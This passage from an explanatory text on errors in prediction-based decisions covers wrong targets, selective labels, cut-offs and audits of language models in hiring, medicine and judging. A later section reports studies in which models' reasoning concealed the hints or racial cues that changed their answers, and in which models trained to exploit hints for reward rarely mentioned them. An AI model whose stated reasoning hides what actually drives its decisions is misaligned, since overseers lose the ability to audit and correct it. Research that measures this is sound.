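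Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. These severity measurements are a useful check on the count of conditions, because the number of diagnoses depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor.

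The score predicted costs almost correctly for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The difference in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

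Adding race to the model would have changed little. Care for Black patients cost about 4% more than care for White patients in the top 5% of scores, and about 3% more at the median score. A cost model that included race would therefore have raised Black patients' predicted costs by roughly those amounts, far too little to make up for a 26% difference in chronic conditions.

Changing the target had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and tested them on patients held out from training.

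| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs from the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients receiving extra help. It comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses patients' actual health in the year the score is meant to predict, so no working model could be expected to match it. The range from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

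The doctors' discretion did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band, and chance could explain the difference.

### Is a wrong target a wrong weight?

Suppose the invented lender is a charity that wants to avoid loans that leave borrowers in hardship. It has no record of hardship, so it predicts its own losses. Savings protect the borrower less than the lender, because the borrower has to spend them to repay. Let hardship therefore be 3D − S plus noise, on the same scale as losses. The formula 3D − 2S is exactly right for losses, but it differs from expected hardship by S, so the mean squared difference is 1.

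Savings have twice the weight they should have if the intended target is hardship. On this view, a wrong target is just another cause of wrong weights. In the health case too, a model trained to predict illness would weigh the same insurance claims differently.

But the −2 doesn't meet the definition of a misweighted factor, which requires that refitting on ample training cases would change the weight. Refitting on losses gives −2 every time. Better fitting can even do harm. With few past loans, the charity might arrive at 3D − 1.5S by chance. Its error on losses is 4.25 instead of 4, but its average squared distance from expected hardship is only 0.25 instead of 1. Refitting as more loans come in will make the formula better at predicting losses but worse at finding hardship.

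If m_A is the average value of the aim for cases with given factors, the distance between the aim and the prediction splits into two parts:

$$m_A - f = (m_A - m_p) + (m_p - f).$$

More data and better methods can reduce the second part, the misfit, but not the first, the gap between the aim and the target. The error from a changed equation splits in the same way, but ordinary monitoring cannot detect a gap between aim and target, because new records contain the same target as the old ones. To detect it, someone has to measure the aim itself for at least some cases, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness. A wrong target deserves a separate category because a system that has one passes the tests for wrong weights and needs a different repair.

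Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts have records of arrests and convictions but not of all crimes. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend and are arrested for it. If half the arrests in one group are false and none are in the other, police arrest 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. A calibrated model of arrests then predicts twice the average risk for the first group.

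In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) use a similar example to argue for telling the model which group a defendant belongs to. The model could then learn that past arrests in one group are weaker evidence about future behaviour. This works when the false arrests affect only a factor. If they also affect the target, group membership would help the model predict false arrests.

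Some developers use convictions as the target instead. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* does so because a conviction requires much stronger evidence, but acknowledges that this target misses crimes that go undetected or never lead to a conviction. Convictions can also be biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite evidence of racial bias in jury decisions.

A target can also be accurate but cover only part of the aim. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. Before a trial, a US judge is mainly supposed to consider whether the defendant will return to court and whether release would endanger the public, so a risk prediction covers most of the decision. At sentencing, the judge also considers culpability, remorse and what punishment the crime deserves, so the same prediction is much less useful, however accurate it is.

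### When outcomes are known only for some people

A lender learns whether a borrower will repay only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return only if a judge releases them. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in their 2018 study of bail decisions.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Half have families who will help them get to court, and 10% of these defendants would fail to appear. Of the other half, 50% would fail to appear. A judge who meets the families releases only the first half, so the court's data contain 50 released defendants, 5 of whom failed to appear. A model fitted to those data predicts a 10% risk for all 100 defendants. If the court relied on the model and released everyone, 30 would fail to appear instead of the predicted 10.

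The data can also overstate the risk. If a judge misread the families and released only the second half, the risk would appear to be 50%. If an analyst recorded jailed defendants as having appeared, because none of them missed a hearing, the first judge's 100 defendants would appear to have an even lower risk, 5%.

By the earlier definitions, this is a changed equation, because the released defendants in the training data have a different average outcome from all defendants with the same record. But nothing in the world has changed, and regular retraining won't help if judges keep selecting the new cases in the same way.

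The bail study partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, use the model to select the riskiest for jail until the release rate matches that of strict judges, and then compare the outcomes with those under the strict judges.

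Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 60. Of the strict judges' 60, 10 fail to appear. The model picks 20 of the lenient judges' 80 for jail. If 7 of the remaining 60 failed to appear, the model chose better than the strict judges. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the lenient judges released all 80 people. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that such comparisons confirm that algorithms can predict risk much more accurately than judges.

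The method tests the model only on defendants whom a lenient judge had already chosen to release, so part of the model's success may be due to that judge's decisions. It also provides no evidence about what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail.

A lender can fill that gap by granting a few loans at random to applicants it would normally refuse. With the cut-off of 4 and bell curves, each test loan would lose about $640 more than an average loan. That is a modest price for finding out whether refused applicants are as risky as the formula predicts. Releasing defendants at random for the same purpose would be much harder to justify.

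Selective labels also affect hiring, where employers see how well people perform only if they hire them, and policing, where crime records depend on where officers patrolled. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who clarified and improved on current rules of thumb and applied their methods to a real criminal justice case.

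### Labels that depend on the question

Even when every case has a label, the labels may depend on how labelers are asked for them. A company that wants to automate a dress code could pay people to note facts, such as whether a skirt is short, and let a program apply the rule. Or it could show people the rule and ask whether each outfit breaks it. If the rule depends only on those facts, the two methods should give the same labels.

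Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that labels derived from factual descriptions don't match people's direct judgments of whether a rule was broken. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments, each of which banned three features. For each rule they collected 2,000 images or texts. Twenty people recorded whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and another twenty judged whether the item broke the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature from the first group as a violation.

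The factual method produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Asking three separate questions gives three chances for a mistaken yes, which may explain part of the difference. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who saw the rule were also less likely to mark the feature as present.

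Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation could harm someone, while a wrong description is merely inaccurate. Another possible explanation is that people who had seen the rule knew the setting, and a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. But when the researchers told the people recording facts about the setting, their labels still differed significantly from the judgments.

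Balagopalan and colleagues found the same difference in models trained on the two sets of labels. Tested against human judgments of violation, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations than the others. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

This comparison assumes that the direct judgments are the correct standard. Balagopalan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that such systems are meant to automate human judgment. Someone who thinks that people enforce rules too loosely could call the factual labels more accurate. But an organisation that trains a model on factual labels and expects it to match its human moderators will get a harsher policy than it had before. The study used invented rules and online workers, so it does not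 measure how large the difference would be for trained inspectors applying real rules.

### Choosing the cut-off

If people are more reluctant to report a violation when a mistake could hurt someone, they are in effect using a higher cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a loan applicant will default, and suppose that the lender can only grant or refuse the loan and that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a false alarm and costs the lender F. Lending to someone who defaults is a miss and costs the lender M.

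Refusing costs F with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Lending has an expected cost of pM. Refusing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)F < pM,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

With F = 1 and M = 4, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. At that probability, both choices have an expected cost of 0.8. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of $1,000 and $4,000 give the same cut-off.

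Much prediction software uses a cut-off of 0.5 by default, which is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 loan applicants a 30% risk of default, and a default costs the lender 4 units while refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender grants all the loans, 30 default, and it loses 120 units. With a cut-off of 0.2, it refuses all the applicants, including 70 who would have repaid, and loses only 70 units. But granting all the loans is correct in 70% of cases, compared with 30% for refusing them all, so a lender that chose its cut-off by the percentage of correct decisions would choose 0.5 and lose more money.

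The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If the model predicted a 25% risk for 100 applicants whose true risk was 10%, the same lender would refuse them all at a cost of 90, when lending would have cost 40.

The lender's cut-off of 4 for its numeric target is right if a loan's interest and fees exceed the average loss by $400. Suppose competition reduces that income by $200 and the lender doesn't change its cut-off. It should now refuse applicants with predictions above 2, so about 14% of applicants get loans on which it can expect to lose money. The lender makes the same wrong decisions as in the earlier example, where every loss rose by 2, but this time every prediction is correct.

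In public decisions, the relative harm of the two kinds of error is often a matter of opinion, but an agency's cut-off implies a value for it. A court that jails everyone with more than a 5% risk of failing to appear is acting as if a missed hearing were 19 times as bad as jailing someone who would have come. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that choosing such cut-offs requires policy judgments, which agencies sometimes make and the builders of the algorithm sometimes make alone.

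In 2019, New York City introduced a new risk tool for recommending which defendants to release. The city set the tool's cut-offs by estimating how far the release rate could rise without more defendants failing to appear in court. The share of Black defendants recommended for release rose from 32% under the old tool to 83.9% under the new one, and the share of white defendants rose from 41% to 83.5%. Since the city changed the model and the cut-offs together, these figures don't show how much of the increase came from better predictions. Judges made the final decisions, and they released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants.

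### Predicting an outcome and improving it

The cut-off rule assumes that the decision-maker knows what the action will achieve. Refusing a loan prevents any loss on it, but offering someone help may not prevent the predicted problem. Suppose 60% of one group of defendants would miss their hearings, and text-message reminders would reduce this to 55%. In another group, 30% would miss their hearings, mostly because they forget, and reminders would reduce this to 10%. A court with only 100 reminders to send would prevent 5 missed hearings by sending them to the high-risk group and 20 by sending them to the low-risk group.

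Ranking people by risk works if those at higher risk also benefit more. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems assume this when they offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs. Even the model trained on chronic conditions depends on this assumption, because it predicts illness rather than how much the programme would help.

Liu and colleagues base a general criticism of automated decision systems on this. They argue that introducing a predictive model is a change of policy, which organisations should judge by its effect on people's lives instead of by the model's accuracy. Organisations should compare the model with simpler alternatives, such as fixed priority categories, and with spending the money on more programme places instead of on ranking people for the existing ones.

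Systems that predict who is at risk have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. Predicting benefit instead of risk does not guarantee better results either. In one large trial, a tool recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

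According to Liu and colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang and colleagues, disputes the legitimacy of basing consequential decisions about people on such predictions. In the Scientific American article *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Wang says that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful, rather than users having to show that they are.

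Ludwig and Mullainathan accept much of the evidence behind these criticisms. They describe the record of algorithms in US criminal justice as disappointing, and cite a review of 19 risk tools used in correctional facilities that rated the tools' predictive validity as moderate at best. They also agree that agencies often allocate social programmes by predicted risk when they should use predicted benefit. But they blame these failures on poor construction and weak regulation, which people can correct, and they insist on comparing algorithms with actual human decisions. In a New Jersey study, judges' predictions of reoffending correlated at only about 0.2 with what 960 defendants did over the next 20 years. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

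This reply is strongest for decisions such as bail, where the action's main effect is known and a better risk prediction can directly improve the choice. It is weaker for programmes that offer help, because predicting more accurately who will drop out of school doesn't show whether an adviser would keep them there. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the help, preferably in a randomised trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves point out that US regulators require trials before a new medicine goes on sale but not before an algorithm is used.

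## The four kinds of error in language models that make decisions

Unlike the models described so far, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, doesn't need a fixed list of factors that somebody chose. A recruiter can paste a CV into a prompt (the text sent to the model) and ask whether to interview the candidate. A clinic can use software to send the model a patient's message and ask whether the patient needs an appointment. Any feature of the text could affect the answer, including its spelling, and nobody can look through the network's billions of coefficients to find how much a given fact counts.

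The earlier definitions can still apply to language models, because they concern a model's inputs and outputs. A factor is any property of the prompt that someone could change. Its weight is how much the decision changes when that property changes and everything else stays the same.

### Finding factors and weights by experiment

Suppose the lender asks a language model to approve or refuse 500 applications written as letters. To test whether spelling affects the model's decisions, the lender sends each letter twice, once without typing errors and once with a few.

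| | Approved with errors | Refused with errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved when clean | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Refused when clean | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The approval rate falls from 60% to 54%, so typing errors have an average weight of −6 percentage points. To check that this isn't chance, the lender looks at the 70 letters whose decision changed. If typing errors made no difference, about 35 of these would have lost their approval, with a standard deviation of about 4. In fact 50 did, which would rarely happen by chance.

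The lender can compare the weight of typing errors with that of debt. If adding $5,000 to the debt in every clean letter cuts approvals from 300 to 210, or 18 percentage points, then a few typing errors lower an applicant's chance of approval about as much as $1,700 of extra debt. This assumes the effect of debt is roughly proportional to its amount.

Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The lender should send the clean letters a second time to measure this. If 30 decisions change on the repeat, typing errors changed 40 more decisions than chance did. Counting changed decisions can reveal effects that cancel out in the approval rate. If typing errors had changed 35 decisions in each direction, the approval rate would have stayed at 60%, but 40 more decisions would still have changed than on the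 repeat.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, recovered many weights at once. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance programmers, covering every combination of chosen values for skills, experience, price, reputation and other attributes. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring on a 10-point scale. Because the attributes varied independently, a linear formula fitted to the 172,800 average scores gives each attribute's effect on the score.

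| Change to a strong candidate's profile | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No past projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female first name instead of male | +0.002 (not significant) |

A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance in the scores, so the scores were close to additive. In the lens model's terms, the judge's consistency R_s was about 0.95, the square root of 0.90. Hoffmann and colleagues varied only these attributes in the profiles, so the result does not rule out that the model also responds to other factors.

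### Names, typing errors and tone

Race and sex are wrong factors in hiring wherever the law forbids employers to use them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real CVs to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the racial gap in interview rates was small for all the models.

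The gap grew when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Adding Meta's name, location and published culture description raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. It disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

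Deleting names would not remove the problem. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni group, open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed internal patterns that they had linked to race using a separate dataset. This suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, although a college can also suggest other things, such as prestige.

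*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way patients write affects the medical advice they get. The researchers altered 61 questions from synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, each in nine ways. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med 20B answered every version. The table gives the average changes across the four models, in percentage points, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the researchers asked the same question again.

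| Alteration | Changed advice on whether to manage at home | Wrong switches to managing at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Typing errors changed a good deal of advice without clearly pushing it towards less care, so they seem to have led to more care in some cases and less in others. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. In a separate test on 1,333 written cases, where the models had to name the disease, each kind of alteration lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average.

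The result for typing errors and spaces is better evidence of a wrong factor than the result for dramatic language. A simple program inserted the errors and spaces, but Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in a dramatic tone and may have changed how ill the patients sounded. Gourabathina and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, but they also used Llama 3 8B to classify the answers. Newer models have replaced all four models, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

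### The order and length of answers

Companies also use language models as judges to compare or grade answers, including answers from other models. Length is a relevant factor because a longer answer may be more complete, but a judge misweights length if it counts it for more or less than the added content deserves. The order of the answers has no bearing on their quality, so it is a wrong factor under the earlier definitions. Its effect resembles misweighting, however, because the same merits count for more in one position than in the other.

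Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the two answers in 439 comparisons and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. This left at least 21 changed verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and at most 6 per 100 for five models from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

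The order of the answers had a larger effect on typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the answers changed 8 more verdicts in 100 than expected by chance for one of these models, Jev 1.13, and 24 more for another, Tev1 4B. Most typed decision models are retrained language models, so a judge can be sensitive to order even if the model it came from is not.

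Length still influences the models' judgements. Lukassen and colleagues added padding to one of two answers to questions in mathematics and science. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answer, while the five models from 2026 penalised it so heavily that padding the better answer often made them choose the worse one. Penalising padding is reasonable, but these models gave it too much weight.

Other tests differ on how much length matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no effect in any of 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred longer answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found them more sensitive to length than to order. Test design probably explains part of the difference. If researchers pad only the worse answer, a judge that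 penalizes padding too heavily looks accurate, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one.

As with the lender's cut-off, a small fault in the weights mainly changes close decisions. In most of the tests on typed decision models, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception, because it changed even confident verdicts. When the researchers had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. However, the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, and a judge should count clarity.

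In all of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the model compares two answers. The tests therefore do not show how a model would mark a single essay, where the order of answers plays no part.

### Context that never reaches the prompt

Missing information is harder to notice with a language model than with a formula, where an empty savings column is obvious. A language model will usually give fluent advice even if the patient forgot to mention a medicine or the software cut off half the medical record.

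*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when prompts left out clinical details. An undated trade article, *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, reports that removing physical examination findings or test results reduces accuracy most, while removing demographic details generally matters less on simpler questions. It also reports that commercial models are more accurate overall but lose more accuracy when key data are missing. One would expect this if they make better use of those data, just as removing savings data affects a lender's formula only if the formula uses savings.

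Some context, such as the user's country, is so ordinary that users don't think to include it. Treatment thresholds and approved medicines differ between countries, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. A doctor in another country who doesn't name it could then get advice that suits the American health system rather than their own.

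### Outdated knowledge and updated models

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it may recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned. If the target is the treatment that current guidelines recommend, a new guideline changes the relation between the facts about a patient and the right answer.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found outdated medical knowledge in all eight language models it tested. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which a model applies an outdated edition of a cancer staging system, assigns a tumour to stage IIIA and therefore recommends the wrong treatment.

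Language models can be less accurate about past medical guidelines than about current ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on what a guideline from a named earlier year recommended. They were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on up-to-date guidelines. A model may therefore retain some superseded rules without linking them to the years when they applied, which would make it unreliable for judging whether a doctor's decision ten years ago was correct at the time.

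Pasting the current guideline into the prompt helps only if the model follows it. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a model may instead rely on what it learned in training, or it may too readily follow supplied text that is wrong.

When a company updates the language model itself, f changes in the decomposition, but m_q stays the same because the world has not changed. The update therefore alters the misfit but not the equation. However, the equation does change for an organisation that uses the model's output as a factor. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk score from a language model is above 7, and the new version gives everyone higher scores. A score of 7 now goes with a lower average loss than before, so the lender will refuse good customers until it raises the cut-off.

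*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring such changes by the share of inputs for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. In another made-up example, the old version decides 800 of 1,000 applications correctly and the new one 850. If the new version corrects 100 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones, it changes 15% of decisions and gets 50 applications wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such cases negative flips and points out that they can occur even when an update clearly improves average performance.

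A model may also change without a new version number. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude models on programming tasks. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems, but chance variation between answers could also explain a single failure, so such comparisons need repeated prompts.

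### Do the stated reasons name the factors?

Asking a language model for its reasons would be easier than running experiments. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this reasoning as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so researchers usually add a factor to the input, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

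Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, the reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

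Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. He gave them 498 questions, each without a hint and with hints pointing to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to that answer, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning had relied openly on the hint. The share of switches where it had ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5% across the models, for the claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

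These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model as likely reasons. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 classified the answers, but 82.6% when a combination of keyword rules and three other models classified the same answers.

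An overseer who reads only the final answers would miss most of the hint's influence, even if the model had described it in its reasoning. In a rougher count by keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Models' stated reasoning has been less faithful in decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful in tasks that a model can solve only step by step. Screening a CV isn't such a task, because almost any CV contains plausible reasons for either decision.

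Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned factors. A language model proposes factors that might matter and writes two versions of each case that differ in the proposed factor, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions differ. The method reports a factor if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction but is cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They used the method to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

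Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one version and acceptable in the other. The two Gemma models' approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when the application's tone was formal, a difference that an audit limited to race and sex would not have found.

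A factor's appearance in the reasoning does not prove that it has a large weight either. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models' did, sometimes with a statement that they were irrelevant to the loan. Only an experiment can establish whether such a statement is true.

### Where the definitions fit and where they strain

The definitions also apply to language models because none of them requires a table of columns or visible coefficients. Psychologists recovered weights from clinicians' judgments much as Hoffmann and colleagues recovered them from Gemini. The distinctions are also useful in practice, since a clinic whose prompts lack test results has a different problem from one whose model reacts to typing errors.

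Experiments can show that a model uses a particular factor, but they cannot show that it uses no wrong ones, because the list of possible factors has no end. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues can find only factors that a language model proposes. It is also hard to change one detail of a text without changing anything else. The search's quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors because the two versions of a case were likely to differ in other ways too.

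Weights also vary with the wording of the prompt. Adding a description of Meta gave weight to a candidate's name, which had barely mattered before. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic details counted for more. The definition of a weight allows for this variation, so an organisation that keeps the same model version and instructions can still measure average weights for its own cases. But it cannot safely rely on an audit of the same model with a different prompt.

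Misweighting is the hardest of the four kinds to apply to general-purpose language models, because the test for it is to refit the model on ample cases from its training population. A general-purpose language model was trained on text and never fitted to the outcomes of this employer's hires or this lender's loans, so there is no such fit to repeat. The weight of −0.5 that Gemini gave to a preference for remote work could be too harsh, too lenient or right. Hoffmann and colleagues propose comparing such weights with those of human recruiters, but recruiters may weigh candidates badly too. A lender with records of past loans has a better standard, because it can fit a formula to the actual losses and check whether the language model gives debt and savings similar relative weights.

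## How to tell the four kinds apart and what repairs each

All four kinds of error appear in a lender's records as gaps between predicted and actual losses, and one change in the world can look like several of them at once. Suppose the invented lender never recorded savings and uses the best debt-only formula, 4D, with an error of 7. A new advertising campaign then attracts different applicants, among whom debt and savings have a correlation of 0 instead of −0.5. The spread of each factor stays the same, and losses still follow 3D − 2S plus noise, but the lender's error rises from 7 to 9 and the best debt-only weight falls from 4 to 3.

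The lender sees only that high-debt borrowers now cost it less than predicted and low-debt borrowers cost it more. It might conclude that debt now matters less, that the formula always gave debt too much weight, or that a factor is missing. By the earlier definitions, the equation has changed, because borrowers with the same recorded debt now have a different average loss. The formula is also missing savings. But it didn't start with the wrong weight on debt, since 4 was right for the old loans.

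The old formula's error of 9 consists of 4 from luck, 4 from missing savings and 1 from the changed relation. Refitting the debt-only formula gives 3D and removes only the last of these, leaving an error of 8, whereas recording savings and using both factors reduces the error to 4. Refitting may also help only temporarily. If the campaign ended and the correlation returned to −0.5, the refitted formula would still have an error of 8, while the old one would have an error of 7.

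### Six tests, cheapest first

It makes sense to check the data feed first, because every later test relies on it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a program fails to match some users to their listening records, it fills in zeros. These users look inactive but are no more likely to leave than before, so zero recorded activity now goes with a lower rate of leaving. This looks exactly like a changed relation between activity and leaving, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

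Suppose a similar fault replaces savings with the average, 0, for a random half of the lender's new applicants. The correct formula, 3D − 2S, then has an error of 6. A lender that mistakes this for drift and refits gets weights of about 3.6 and −1.7 and an error of 5.7. Repairing the feed and keeping the old formula reduces the error to 4. If the lender repairs the feed but keeps the refitted weights, the error is 4.2, because those weights were fitted to the broken data. To find such faults, the lender can count blanks and default values by date, check how old each value is, and rerun old applications through the current software to see whether it produces the same factor values.

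The check should also cover what happens after the prediction. In *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild*, an essay for lawyers, Scott (2025) gives the example of a shop's website that attaches a clothing-size tool's recommendations to the wrong products. Customers return the clothes, and the model gets the blame.

If the feed is sound, the lender can plot the misses (actual loss minus prediction) by date and against each factor. In the campaign example, the plot against debt reveals the change much sooner than the mean squared error does. With 100 new loans, chance typically moves the mean squared error by about 1.3, so a rise of 2 could easily be chance. But the misses fall by 1 for each extra unit of debt, and chance typically moves that slope by only 0.28.

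A slope suggests a wrong weight for that factor, and a level shift suggests a general rise or fall in losses. If there is a jump on a particular date, the lender can look for a cause, such as a software release or a new law. A missing factor usually leaves no pattern in these plots, because the fitted weights already account for the part of it that can be predicted from the recorded factors. It shows up as wide scatter until its correlation with a recorded factor changes.

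Calibration plots for separate groups help to locate the fault. Suppose the campaign ran in one region, which supplies half the new loans. Predictions match actual losses on average in both regions, so comparing regional averages doesn't reveal the fault. But when predicted losses rise by 1, actual losses rise by only 0.75 in the campaign region, while in the other region they rise by 1, as they should. Refitting one formula for everyone would give debt a weight of 3.5 and raise the error in the unaffected region from 7 to 7.25. Giving debt a separate weight in the campaign region avoids this increase.

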